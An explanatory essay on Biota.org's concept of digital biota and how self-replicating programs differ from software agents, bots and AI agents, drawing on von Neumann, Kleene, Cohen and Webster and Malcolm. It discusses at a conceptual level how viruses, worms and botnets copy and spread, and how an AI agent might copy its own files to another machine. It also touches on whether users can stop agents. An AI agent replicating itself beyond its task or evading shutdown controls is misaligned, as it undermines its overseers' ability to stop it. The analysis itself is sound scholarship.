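# Digital biota and how they differ from AI agents, bots and other software agents

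## The Biota.org definition of digital biota

Digital biota is a name for software that copies itself and runs without a person directing it. The name comes from biology, where the biota of a place is everything that lives there. Biota.org, a group of programmers, scientists and artists around the virtual-worlds designer Bruce Damer, adopted it in the late 1990s for programs ranging from computer viruses to simulated creatures that breed and evolve. The group distinguished digital biota from artificial intelligences, software agents and bots, which mostly carry out tasks for a user or an operator. It reasoned that these other programs have limited control of themselves, serve goals set from outside and do not reproduce.

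That boundary involves agency, self-replication, evolution and autonomy, which do not always occur together. A worm copies itself from computer to computer without evolving. A bot that posts weather reports can run for years without supervision and never copy itself. Whether a program copies itself matters to anyone who has to stop it, because shutting down one copy achieves little if the program has already made others.

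### The group and its conferences

*Nerve Garden* (1998), by Damer, Marcelo and Revi, traces the idea for the group to the summer of 1994, when Damer visited the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Students there were installing their first Web browsers and watching films of block-shaped creatures that the computer artist Karl Sims had evolved in simulation. It seemed possible to put such creatures into online worlds where thousands of people could experiment with them. Biota.org started in mid-1996 as a special interest group of the Contact Consortium, an organisation for virtual worlds on the Internet. Damer calls himself Biota.org's founder, but *Confirmed speakers*, the speaker list for the group's first conference, lists him as a co-founder.

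He was using the term by 29–30 November 1996, the date on a mission statement he reprinted in DigitalSpace's *Genetic Algorithms and the Evolution of Virtual Spaces*, a chapter of his 1997 book on avatars (the figures that stand for users in virtual worlds). The statement mentions software viruses, evolving genetic algorithms and "other forms of what we call 'digital biota'". The "we" suggests that the group already used the term, but it doesn't prove that anyone in the group coined it.

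The first conference, Digital Burgess, met at Banff in the Canadian Rockies from 29 August to 1 September 1997. Bengtson (1997), in *New alliances for palaeontology*, called it Damer's brainchild. The organisers limited it to fifty places, according to *Digital Burgess Conference Follow-up*, and took the participants on a sixteen-mile hike to the Burgess Shale. This quarry contains fossils from the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of many-celled animals appeared some 550 million years ago. The hike related to a question Damer had asked in *Digital Burgess Conference Announcement* about what would happen if a second such explosion took place inside computers, and what forms "opportunistic digital biota" would then take.

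The palaeontologist Roy Plotnick writes in *Digital Burgess Conference Reviews* that natural scientists at Banff used computers to model evolution, while many of the artists and computer scientists used evolution to model the future of computers. Damer's talk belonged with the second group. The definition of digital biota probably does too, since people who expected new life to turn up on the Internet had reason to leave room for forms that nobody had seen yet.

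A second conference followed at Magdalene College, Cambridge, on 10–13 September 1998. Its announcement, *Digital Biota II* (1998), renamed the Banff meeting "Digital Biota 1". The Cambridge conference's sponsors included CyberLife Technology, the company behind the artificial-life game *Creatures*. According to Damer, the group held or joined two more conferences, in 1999 and 2001, and continued until 2015, and he revived it in 2021 to support research into the origin of life.

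### What counts as digital biota

Biota.org published its definition on an undated web page, *Cyber-biology*. The page refers to "this new century", which suggests it was written in about 2000 or soon after. It defines digital biota as "a class of self-replicating autonomous software objects" and lists the things that can embody them.

The definition lists computer viruses and worms first, with the word "benevolent" in brackets before them. A virus is code that inserts itself into other programs or documents. When somebody runs an infected program, the virus also runs and looks for more files to infect. A worm is a complete program that copies itself from one machine to the next, usually over a network, without needing a host file. *WebAL Comes of Age*, a survey of artificial life on the Web by Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues, traces viruses back to the mainframes of the 1970s. The worm that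 Robert Morris released in November 1988 was among the first to spread through the Internet and do widespread damage.

The next group is artificial life programs. Artificial life is the study of living processes through imitations built in software, robots or chemicals. The computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986. Creatures reproduce in some artificial life programs but not in others. In Craig Reynolds's Boids, for instance, the simulated birds do not reproduce. They move as a convincing flock, with each bird following three rules: keep clear of its neighbours, match their average heading, and stay near their average position.

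A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the present states of the cells around it. The best known is John Conway's Game of Life. DigitalSpace's *We Are Not Alone*, another chapter of Damer's book, reproduces its rules. Every cell has eight neighbours. An occupied cell stays occupied if two or three of its neighbours are occupied, and otherwise empties. An empty cell fills if exactly three of its neighbours are occupied. Simple rules like these can produce patterns that move across the grid, and some automata contain loops that build copies of themselves.

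A genetic algorithm is a search method in which an outer program scores a set of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with small changes or combines them, discards the rest and repeats the cycle. In an example from Damer's book, Eric Bucci, a student at the University of Texas at Austin, began with eight random virtual buildings and ran the cycle for sixty generations. The algorithm varied both the structure and the surface texture of the buildings, but scored only their structure.

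The last item is "general adaptive networks", a phrase that the group left unexplained.

The list fits the words "self-replicating" only loosely. Two sentences later, the group itself wrote that digital biota are only "usually capable of reproduction". On a charitable reading, a sterile biote might still belong to a class whose other members replicate, just as a mule is an animal although it can't breed. That would cover a worm with a broken copying routine, but not Boids, where nothing replicates at all, even though Damer includes Boids in his own tour of the forms of digital biota. It also wouldn't cover the group's first project, Nerve Garden, which opened in August 1997. Some three hundred visitors to a computer graphics conference grew plants from simple growth rules and placed them on a shared virtual island. Damer and colleagues conceded that the garden contained no autonomous, self-replicating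 objects.

Another possible reading is that only some genetic algorithms qualify, since the group wrote that digital biota "can be embodied by" the things on the list. But it is unclear which ones would. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, the candidates do not copy themselves, and the program that copies them is never copied. Cellular automata raise a similar problem, since a loop may replicate on the grid while the grid and its rule stay the same. In both cases, the list names the system that contains the things being copied.

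The sentence about autonomy has the same problem. The group wrote that, once released, digital biota "live or die by their own decisions" as they interact with their environment. That is a fair, if colourful, description of creatures that compete for memory in a simulated world, but it doesn't fit Bucci's buildings or the cells in the Game of Life, which make no decisions. Bucci's scoring rule determined which buildings survived.

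The word "released" also implies that someone should release such programs. At Banff, the biologist Tom Ray, who built the digital ecosystem Tierra, proposed setting aside ten percent of the Internet as a nature reserve for evolving software. Langton had been more cautious in 1990, when he warned artificial life researchers to make sure their products could not escape into computer networks.

The definition doesn't require digital biota to evolve. They "can evolve" if they can also mutate and natural selection affects them to some degree. The definition therefore covers both a worm that always makes perfect copies of itself and a population that changes with every generation.

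The word "benevolent" is also odd because it concerns what a program's author wanted or whom the program helps, while the rest of the definition concerns what the program does or how it works. Two viruses can have identical copying routines even though one deletes files and the other compresses them. If benevolence is a condition, only one of them is digital biota, and nobody could tell which from the way it replicates. Perhaps the group only meant to say which viruses it approved of, without excluding the others. The 1996 mission statement supports this reading, since Damer listed "software viruses" there without calling them benevolent. People also disagree about whether a benevolent virus is possible.

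The "general adaptive networks" on the group's list may be neural networks, which Damer's tour includes. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units and learns when training adjusts the strengths of the connections. If the group meant these, its definition has a problem that is more obvious now than it was in 2000. Today's AI models are neural networks, so they count as digital biota, but they are also artificial intelligences, which the group excluded by name. The phrase may have meant something else. The Banff announcement offered "general complex adaptive systems" as a possible topic, a much vaguer category that includes economies and ecosystems. Or the group may have been thinking of programs like Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld, in which a neural network serves as the brain of a simulated creature and it is the creature that reproduces. On that reading, a network is part of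 a digital biote and is not alive by itself. But the group listed networks alongside viruses and worms, without indicating that they were parts of something larger.

### What others call the same programs

The term doesn't appear to have spread much beyond the people who organised the conferences. Bengtson's review of the Banff conference in the palaeontology journal *Lethaia* referred to a computer-based "biota", with the word in quotation marks. Times Higher Education mentioned Digital Biota 2, but as the name of an event. Even the page with the definition uses "digital organisms" when describing how the creatures should look on screen.

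"Digital organism" is the name that lasted. The biology journal *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* published the review *The biology of digital organisms* in 2002, and Taylor and colleagues use the term for the inhabitants of Ray's system. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) still uses it, discussing its forerunners under the heading "Digital Organisms and Self-Replication". "Self-replicating program" is the plainer alternative, and "Digital Life" appears as a name for the field.

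These terms are not quite synonyms for digital biota, because most researchers who speak of digital organisms require them to evolve. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) acknowledges that viruses and worms replicate but sets them apart because they cannot evolve. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* attributes the difference to how programs copy themselves. Programs in Avida, a widely used research platform, copy themselves imperfectly, and the resulting mutations let them adapt, whereas ordinary viruses do not change in this way.

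Later definitions usually exclude genetic algorithms too, because the programs do not reproduce themselves. Schmidgall argues that without self-reproduction, the experimenter has to design the selection by hand, as a breeder does. *introduction to digital evolution* makes the same comparison with dog breeding and adds that only some very broad definitions include evolutionary algorithms. Biota.org's definition therefore includes two kinds of program that a strict reading of the later literature would exclude: those that replicate without evolving and those that evolve without replicating themselves.

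### What the group left out

Biota.org called artificial intelligences, software agents and bots "semi-autonomous objects". It wrote that they generally have only limited control of their own functioning, operate according to outside goals, and do not reproduce. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and the group did not say how to classify a program that fits only part of this description. For example, a program that copies itself across a network solely to serve its owner reproduces like digital biota but follows outside goals like a bot.

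Other writers of the period did not distinguish digital biota from software agents. The article *Viruses Are Good for You* uses self-replicating programs, "autonomous Net agents" and digital organisms as names for the same thing, with "computer viruses" as the old-fashioned term. Damer himself was less strict in 1997 than the later definition. He guessed that life on the Internet might resemble a slime mould, whose separate cells join into one body and then split up again, and he took the search agents then indexing the Web as a hint that such a form was possible.

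The contrast about control looks weaker when applied to actual programs. A simple virus follows a routine its author fixed in advance, while a search agent picks its next page according to what it has just found. The group did not say whether control meant making choices in response to circumstances, which the agent does more than the virus, or running without any operator being able to call the program back, which is far truer of the virus.

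Outside goals are just as awkward, because people at both conferences hoped to put digital biota to work. The Cambridge announcement predicted that their successors would carry out "useful but mundane tasks that humans no longer wish to perform". Chris Winter of British Telecom told the Banff meeting that his company needed ten percent more software every year but could not get the programmers to write it, so it meant to try evolving it. Such software would presumably serve the company's goals.

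Even for reproduction, which seems the clearest of the three contrasts, counting copies isn't enough, because the count doesn't show who made them. A successful bot may exist in thousands of copies because thousands of people installed it.

Each contrast is more useful as a question about a particular program than as a judgment about a whole category. How much of its own operation does the program control, and how much have its author and operator already decided? Whose goals does it pursue, and could it have any that nobody gave it? Does it copy itself, or does someone else copy it?

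## What software agents, bots and AI agents are

Biota.org excluded software agents from digital biota without defining the term. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of an agent and found no general agreement. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. That includes every program if input counts as sensing and output as acting. Another definition required agents to act in the real world, which excluded all software.

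### Actors and delegates

Franklin and Graesser noticed that the definitions drew on two common uses of the word "agent". An agent can be someone who acts (an actor) or someone who acts in place of another person with permission (a delegate), as a lawyer does for a client. Every delegate is also an actor, so Franklin and Graesser based their definition on acting and left delegation out.

Their "autonomous agent" is part of some environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions can also affect what it senses later. On this definition, every agent is reactive (it responds in good time to changes around it), autonomous (it controls its own actions), goal-oriented (it does more than respond to those changes) and temporally continuous (it keeps running).

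A payroll program fails this test. It reads employee records and prints cheques, but the cheques don't normally affect the records it reads next time. It also runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. Even if it started itself on a fixed day each month, its output still wouldn't affect its later input. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, described the user as the one who acts and the program as the instrument, like a carpenter using a hammer.

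A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result as a risk of having any definition. It shows how little they meant by "its own agenda", since a thermostat's only goal is to keep a room within a temperature range, and its maker built that goal in. A bacterium also meets the definition, and it reproduces while a thermostat does not, so being an agent does not depend on reproduction.

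A program's task isn't enough to determine whether it is an agent. A spell checker that runs when the user asks for it is typically not an agent, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they appear might be.

Franklin and Graesser listed further properties that only some agents have, such as learning, communicating with other agents, and mobility. The list does not include reproduction. The closest property is mobility, which lets an agent move itself from one machine to another, usually by sending a copy and ending the original. If the original kept running, the agent would be hard to distinguish from a worm.

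### Viruses as software agents

Franklin and Graesser then classified agents the way biologists classify species. They divided agents into biological, robotic and computational agents, and computational agents into software agents and artificial life agents. They split software agents further into task-specific agents, entertainment agents and computer viruses.

Their example of a task-specific agent was Sumpy, a program that maintained the files on a UNIX computer. Sumpy moved from directory to directory, compressed some files, backed up others and paused when the computer was busy. Their example of an entertainment agent was Julia, which moved around a text-based online world and chatted with the people there.

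Biota.org counted viruses as digital biota and excluded software agents, but Franklin and Graesser classified viruses as software agents. They also placed artificial life agents alongside software agents in the same family. Under their scheme, being an agent doesn't distinguish Sumpy from digital biota, because viruses and evolving creatures are agents too.

Some viruses may not belong in the scheme. Franklin and Graesser listed viruses as a known type of agent but didn't check them against the definition. The simplest virus runs only when an infected program does, so it is idle most of the time, like the payroll program. It does affect what it senses later, because it finds fewer clean files the next time it runs. But it isn't temporally continuous unless it stays in the computer's memory or all its copies together count as one agent. A worm that keeps running and scanning for new machines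 meets the definition more easily.

The contradiction mostly disappears if Biota.org was talking about agents that act on someone else's behalf. Its definition page, *Cyber-biology*, contrasts digital biota with objects that follow outside goals, and many definitions of the time described agents that way. Under IBM's definition, which Franklin and Graesser quoted, intelligent agents carry out operations for a user or another program. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) lists several more definitions. One describes agents as programs that "implement user delegation", and another as "semi-autonomous computer programs" that assist the user, which is close to Biota.org's own "semi-autonomous objects". The paper itself describes artificial agents as advanced tools that work more or less independently of the people who delegated agency to them.

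If "agent" can mean either an actor or a delegate, Franklin and Graesser and Biota.org can both be right. A virus is an actor but usually not anyone's delegate, while Sumpy is both an actor and a delegate.

A worm can arguably be a delegate, though, if someone writes it to steal passwords and send them back. The owners of the infected machines gave no permission, but a delegate needs permission only from the person it acts for, who in this case is the worm's author. A worm that someone released out of curiosity, with no task beyond spreading, is not a delegate, even if the two worms have identical copying routines.

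Delegating a task to an agent doesn't guarantee control over the agent either. Franklin and Graesser warned that a user might be unable to call back a mobile agent once it was on the Internet.

### Kinds of bot

A bot is a program that performs tasks or posts messages automatically, normally for an operator. Most bots are therefore delegates, but the word "bot" covers very different programs.

A crawler collects web pages. It starts from a list of addresses, downloads the pages, extracts their links and adds them to the list. Its operator may use the results to build a search index or to train an AI model. A crawler only just meets Franklin and Graesser's definition. It changes little on the sites it visits, but the links it follows determine what it reads next. Website owners can publish a file named robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, but a crawler can ignore it.

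A chat bot, such as Julia, holds conversations, and many businesses now use chat bots to answer customers. A social media bot posts, follows other users or shares messages through an account. One operator may run many such accounts, but neither kind of bot copies itself.

In computer security, "bot" often means a machine infected with malware that lets a remote operator control it, or the malware itself. A botnet is a group of these machines under common control. IEEE, the engineering association, gives the example of bots that flood a server with traffic to exhaust its capacity. According to a cybersecurity report quoted by IT Law Wiki, the benefits to an attacker include repeating malicious tasks quickly and controlling systems "en masse". The owner of an infected machine usually doesn't know that someone else is controlling it.

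One piece of malware can be both a worm and a bot, possibly at the same time. For example, a program might break into a computer, scan the network for other machines with the same flaw and copy itself to them. It is a worm while it spreads this way. Each copy then contacts the operator's server and waits. When the operator names a target, all the copies send traffic to it, and they are now acting as bots.

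Biota.org's definition left mixed cases like this one open. If the police seize the server, the operator can no longer direct the attack, but the copies may keep spreading because they don't need the server to do so.

Companies now dispute whether an agent that fetches web pages for a user should be treated as a crawler or a personal assistant. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, contains such an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that Perplexity compares the agent to a human assistant and argues that rules for crawlers shouldn't bind it. In effect, the company claims that the agent should have the same access as its user. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers to evade websites' blocks.

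### The parts of an AI agent

Comet belongs to the newest group of software agents, AI agents, in which an AI model, usually a language model, chooses and takes actions through tools. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) recorded each system's base model, reasoning method and use of tools. A fuller list would also include the harness and memory.

The model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. On disk, it is a set of files containing the strengths of the network's connections. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own, it can't open a file or send an email.

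The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It sends the model instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. A tool might be a web search, a program that edits files, or a terminal for running commands. Memory is whatever the harness stores and gives back to the model later, such as notes from an earlier session.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails:

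1. The harness passes the request to the model.
2. The model produces a request to run the test.
3. The harness checks whether the agent has permission, runs the test and adds the error message to the conversation.
4. The model reads the longer conversation and requests a change to a file.
5. The harness makes the change and runs the test again when the model asks for it.

The cycle continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. During the cycle, the agent meets Franklin and Graesser's definition because each edit changes the files that it reads next. The agent also acts on the programmer's behalf.

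Staufer and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude Code as their sample entry. Users can choose among Claude models. The agent reads and edits files, runs commands, connects to other services, and keeps its memory in a hierarchy of text files. By default it needs permission to run a command or edit a file, but in an automatic mode it can take many steps without asking. The user can stop it at any time.

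An instance is one running copy of an agent. Starting another instance doesn't usually require another copy of the model, because many instances can send requests to the same stored model while each keeps its own conversation, files and permissions. Nearly all of the thirty products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, which mostly run on computers that the models' developers control or rent. "Copying an AI agent" could mean any of three things that differ greatly in difficulty: starting a new session, moving the harness and its memory to another machine, or duplicating the model itself.

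A person usually starts an instance by opening the program and typing a request. Some business products start one in response to an event, such as an email arriving or a database changing. Staufer and colleagues found six products that could then work without human involvement during the task, though someone at the business had set up the trigger beforehand.

Some harnesses also let an agent start more instances to work on parts of a task. This is closer to reproduction, because the agent's own output causes another instance to run. But the developer provided this ability, and the harness normally stops the new instances when they finish their work.

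Users can't always stop a single instance. Twenty of the thirty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, even though they could run autonomously. On some business platforms, users could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

### Definitions of AI agents since 2025

Recent definitions of AI agents put more weight on what an agent can accomplish than Franklin and Graesser's did. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, and proposed four dimensions of agency. They graded each dimension from zero to five, so a system can be more of an agent in one respect than in another.

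Autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction or control, can be graded in levels. A system's principal is the person or group it acts for, or occasionally another AI system. At level zero, the system can act only as its principal dictates. At level five, it performs every task without oversight.

Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, and it depends partly on the kind of environment. Complete control of a simulated world gets the same score as limited control of physical objects.

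Goal complexity is the ability to break a goal into smaller ones and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the scales to four systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scored three for autonomy but only one each for efficacy and generality. Waymo's self-driving car scored four for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but two for generality. The 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, scored lower than the car for autonomy but higher for generality.

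Kasirzadeh and Gabriel didn't score any malware. A simple worm would probably score near the top for autonomy, since it needs no oversight, and near the bottom for goal complexity and generality. None of the four scales measures whether an agent copies itself. A worm's efficacy might grow with its numbers, but only if all the copies are treated as a single agent. They ask when one agent becomes a different agent, but they consider new tools, memory or uses, not copying.

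Staufer and colleagues chose not to offer a definition of their own. They built on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's work, among others, to decide which products belonged in their index, and all four of their criteria had to be met:

- **Autonomy:** the agent performs most of its work independently, although it may need a person for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity:** it takes a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.
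- **Environmental interaction:** it can choose its tools and change things on a computer.
- **Generality:** it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

Worms and most crawlers can be software agents in Franklin and Graesser's sense, but they would not be AI agents in this sense because they would fail at least the requirement for generality.

Staufer and colleagues also recorded 45 kinds of information about each product, from its price to its emergency stop, but none concerns copying. They use "autonomy" to mean only that the system runs without a person in the loop, not that it has a will of its own.

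*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects the attributes of agentic AI from 21 scholarly works. These attributes include autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals and coordination with other agents. Agents can coordinate whether a person started all of them or one of them started the rest.

Neither Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nor Staufer and colleagues define AI agents by whether they reproduce. A coding agent given a working routine for copying itself to other machines would still meet all four of the index's criteria. Biota.org's remark that artificial intelligences and software agents "do not reproduce" is therefore better understood as an observation about the programs of its day. Under the newer definitions, a program could be both an AI agent and a digital biote.

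### Five programs compared

The table applies three tests to five programs. The organism from Tierra, Tom Ray's digital ecosystem, is a short self-replicating program in a virtual machine. *Introduction to digital evolution* uses "computational agents" for members of evolving digital populations in general, and this usage fits Franklin and Graesser's scheme better than it fits Biota.org's. The other entries describe typical cases, so the worm has no remote operator and the coding agent has no special copying routine.

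| Program | Senses and acts over time | Acts for a principal | Copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No. It runs once and stops | No. The employer uses it as a tool | No |
| Crawler | Yes, on the Web | Yes, for its operator | No |
| Worm | Yes, on a network | Only if its author gave it a task to do for them | Yes |
| Tierra organism | Yes, inside the virtual machine | No | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes, while a task lasts | Yes, for its user | No. A user, an event or the harness starts each instance |

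## What it takes for a program to copy itself

To copy itself, a program has to produce all of its own parts, including the part that does the copying. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that two seemingly obvious claims about self-reproduction contradict each other. Living things reproduce, and over long periods their descendants have become more complex. But a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it needs a complete plan of the product as well as the means to carry out the plan. If that holds for all machines, each generation should be simpler than the one before.

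In one of von Neumann's models, a machine is a rectangle of cells on a grid, and its plan is a row of cells that records the state of every cell in the rectangle. The plan contains one number for each cell, six more for size and position, and punctuation between the numbers. For a machine of n cells, the plan takes up at least 2n + 12 cells, so it can't fit inside the machine. Attaching it to the outside doesn't seem to help, because the machine then has to reproduce the plan as well as itself, which apparently requires a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

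### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann escaped the regress by giving the plan to two different machines, one that follows it and one that merely duplicates it. His self-reproducing automaton has four parts:

- The constructor, A, reads a description and builds the machine it describes from loose parts nearby.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without building anything.
- The control, C, operates A and B in turn.
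- The description, written φ(A + B + C), is a long chain of simple parts that works like a punched tape.

Reproduction then takes three steps:

1. C starts B, which uses up the description and produces two copies of it.
2. C starts A, which follows one copy to build a new A + B + C and uses up that copy in the process.
3. C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts both loose.

The offspring is now exactly what the parent was at the start, but the parent has given away its description and can't reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the book, noted that if B makes three copies of the description instead of two, the parent keeps one and both machines can reproduce.

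φ(A + B + C) describes only the three machines and not itself, so no description of the description is needed. The offspring gets its description from the copier, which can duplicate any tape. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann first specified A, B and C to work for any machine X and only then chose A + B + C as X.

Von Neumann had the copier read a description of the parent instead of inspecting the parent itself, because a description doesn't change while the copier reads it. The parent is active, so the copier would have to stimulate a part to find out what state it is in, and that could set off changes elsewhere in the machine.

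If the description also includes some further machine D, the parent builds D along with everything else, even though reproduction doesn't need it. Similarly, a computer virus can carry a routine that deletes files, which it doesn't need to reproduce.

Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine for which it has a description. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a judgement that such universality is "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted the minimum for machines that can evolve, not the simplest way to make a copy. Christopher Langton later found a much smaller self-copying pattern, a loop of cells on a grid. Instructions circulate inside the loop and extend an arm, which turns corners until it has formed a second loop after 151 steps.

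### Programs that print themselves

Anyone who tries to write a program that prints its own text meets the same regress. *Computer Viruses* (Gladychev, 2019) shows how the direct approach fails. The programmer writes an instruction to print the program's text and puts that text in quotation marks. The text includes the instruction, which includes the quoted text, so the programmer never finishes writing it.

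This short program in the language Python avoids the problem:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. The template is the whole program with a gap, written %r, where the template belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of s and prints the result, which is the same two lines. The \n produces a line break, and %% prints as a single %. The template contains no copy of itself, just as von Neumann's description doesn't describe itself. The program uses the template twice, once as a pattern to follow and once as text to copy.

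The logician Stephen Kleene proved that the trick works for much more than printing. His second recursion theorem guarantees that, for any procedure f that a computer can carry out on two inputs, there is a program e that gives the same result as f(e, x) on every input x. So for anything a computer can do with the text of a program, there is a program that does it with its own text.

If f returns the program text it receives, then e prints itself. Gladychev also considers an f that receives a program text and all the files on a computer, and replaces every program with that text while leaving the data files alone. The theorem then guarantees an e that replaces every program on the computer with itself, as a crude virus would.

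The theorem doesn't depend on an operating system or on programs being able to read files. Gladychev notes that real programs can usually copy themselves more easily by reading the file that contains them, but making that file unreadable to them wouldn't by itself rule out self-copying. The theorem only covers what a program can compute. It doesn't guarantee that the program will be able to save the copy or that anyone will run it.

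That last step matters for a working copy. According to *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995), von Neumann's constructor had to build a new machine and then start it. The Python program only displays text on a screen.

### Copies that differ from the original

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself". His sample virus looks for a program file that doesn't begin with 1234567, the number that marks files it has already infected. It attaches a copy of itself to the front of that file and then runs the program the user started, so the user notices only a slight delay.

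Cohen's definition requires infection but not damage. He counted as a virus a program that asks the user for permission, then infects other programs and compresses them to save disk space. He did not count programs that spread through networks, known as worms, because they leave other programs unmodified. Webster (2008), in *Formal Models of Reproduction*, does class worms as viruses because they also copy themselves. Both accept that worms make copies and disagree only about what the word "virus" covers.

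The phrase "possibly evolved" allows a copy to differ from its parent. Some viruses rewrite their own code whenever they spread. They rename variables, reorder instructions or insert instructions that do nothing, so that antivirus software can't detect them by a fixed pattern. It makes sense to count this as replication even though no two copies match.

Cohen's formal theory treats a virus as a viral set, which contains all the forms its code can take. Roughly, when a computer runs any member of the set, it produces a member that may differ from the one it ran. A virus that always makes exact copies has a viral set with one member.

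Which programs belong in the set is partly a matter of judgement. If it contained every possible program, any program that produced another program would count as copying itself. A sensible set contains only versions that behave in the same way and, most importantly, can go on copying themselves.

### Webster and Malcolm's four types

Von Neumann's automaton contains its own description and the machinery to build a copy from it, but many reproducers need outside help. In *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, Webster and Malcolm (2007) classified reproducers by the help they need. They borrowed the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for an opportunity that the surroundings offer an animal, such as shelter in a cave. Their classification depends on whether a reproducer supplies its own description and its own reproductive mechanism, meaning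 whatever turns the description into a copy.

A Type I reproducer supplies both. Von Neumann's automaton belongs here, with its tape and its machinery, and so does Langton's loop.

A Type II reproducer supplies the description but depends on something else for at least part of the mechanism. The T4 virus, for example, injects its genes into a bacterium, whose machinery then makes new viruses.

Type III is the reverse, because the reproducer has the mechanism but gets its description from outside. One example is a compiler, which turns source code, the text that programmers write, into a program that a computer can run. If a user gives a compiler its own source code, it builds another copy of itself. Webster and Malcolm couldn't easily find a living example, so they imagined a bacterium that had lost its genes.

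A Type IV reproducer needs outside help both to get its description and to make the copy. A photocopier, for example, scans a page to get the description and then prints the copy, so the page contributes only its appearance. Webster and Malcolm, who regard Type IV as trivial reproduction, also put gliders in this class. Gliders are patterns in Conway's Game of Life that move across the grid because the grid's rule recreates them one position further on.

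Dependence also varies within a type. A T4 virus without its injecting apparatus would still be Type II, but it would need more help than a normal one.

### Six programs

Webster and Malcolm analysed in detail a simple virus that infects files. It identifies the file it is running from, copies its own lines one by one into a temporary file, adds them to the front of another program and deletes the temporary file. When they counted only the computer's file store as outside help, they classified the virus as Type III, because it needed the file store to locate its own text. When they also counted the operating system's functions, they classified it as Type IV.

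Webster's thesis classifies typical file viruses as Type I, and viruses that carry their own source code and use a compiler on the infected machine as Type II. Together, the two works place file viruses in all four types.

Comparing programs requires deciding what to take for granted. The table treats the operating system as part of the background, like the laws of physics when a bacterium divides. Only the file virus's placement comes from the literature, from Webster. The other five come from applying the same two questions to programs that Webster and Malcolm's 2007 paper doesn't classify.

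| Program | Supplies its own description? | Supplies its own mechanism? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-printing program | Yes, in its template | Partly. Someone has to save and run the printed text | II |
| File virus | Yes | Yes | I, according to Webster |
| Worm | Yes, from its own file | Yes. It sends the copy and starts it | I |
| Candidate in a genetic algorithm | Debatable | No. The outer program copies it | II or IV |
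| Bot installed by its operator | No. The operator supplies the installation file | No. The operator installs it | IV |
| AI agent told to copy its own files | Yes for the harness and memory, usually not for the model | Yes, through its tools | I or III |

The worm's classification is the least certain, because it can only spread if another machine accepts its code and runs it. Webster and Malcolm's *Formal Affordance-based Models of Computer Virus Reproduction* includes network services and even the user among a virus's possible helpers. If the flawed service on the receiving machine counts as a helper, the worm is Type II and resembles T4 in its bacterium. An email worm that runs only when someone opens an attachment also needs the user.

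A candidate in a genetic algorithm has no mechanism, but it may have a description. Webster classifies von Neumann's tape, taken alone, as Type II because the tape is a description that needs a constructor. A candidate that consists of a string of numbers is much like that tape. It is also much like the photocopied page, since it does nothing while the outer program reads and duplicates it.

The AI agent is harder to classify because it is unclear how much of it has to be copied. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to copy its own files to another computer. The agent finds the directory, issues the copy commands through its harness and starts the new instance. If the agent is just the harness and its memory, it has supplied everything and is Type I. But the original harness and its copy will normally share one model on the developer's computers. If the model is part of the agent, the agent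 lacks a large part of its own description, and only the developer could supply it. An agent whose model is stored on the same disk could copy the model too.

The new instance also doesn't receive the user's instruction to copy itself, so copying stops after one generation unless the files contain that instruction.

### How much the operating system does

Taking the operating system for granted may seem to assume from the start that a program can copy itself. A program only requests a write to disk, and the operating system carries it out. Webster gives an extreme example, a one-line Unix script that has the system copy the script's file under a new name. One could argue that the system replicates the script and that no software fully replicates itself.

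By that reasoning, nothing else copies itself either. Von Neumann's automaton needs a supply of loose parts, and Langton's loop works only because the grid's rule keeps changing its cells. Webster proved that any model in which the reproducer contributes something can be redrawn so that a new entity, such as the laws of nature, makes the contribution instead. If bacteria were modelled this way, they would not count as reproducing themselves.

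The objection does show that a program can easily copy itself on a modern computer. Von Neumann warned that if the elementary parts are too large, one has "defined the whole problem away", and a command that copies a whole file is a very large part. A program's ability to replicate is therefore weak evidence that it is complex or lifelike. Replication can still distinguish one program from another, because a worm uses the operating system's copying command on itself, while a weather bot with access to the same command does not.

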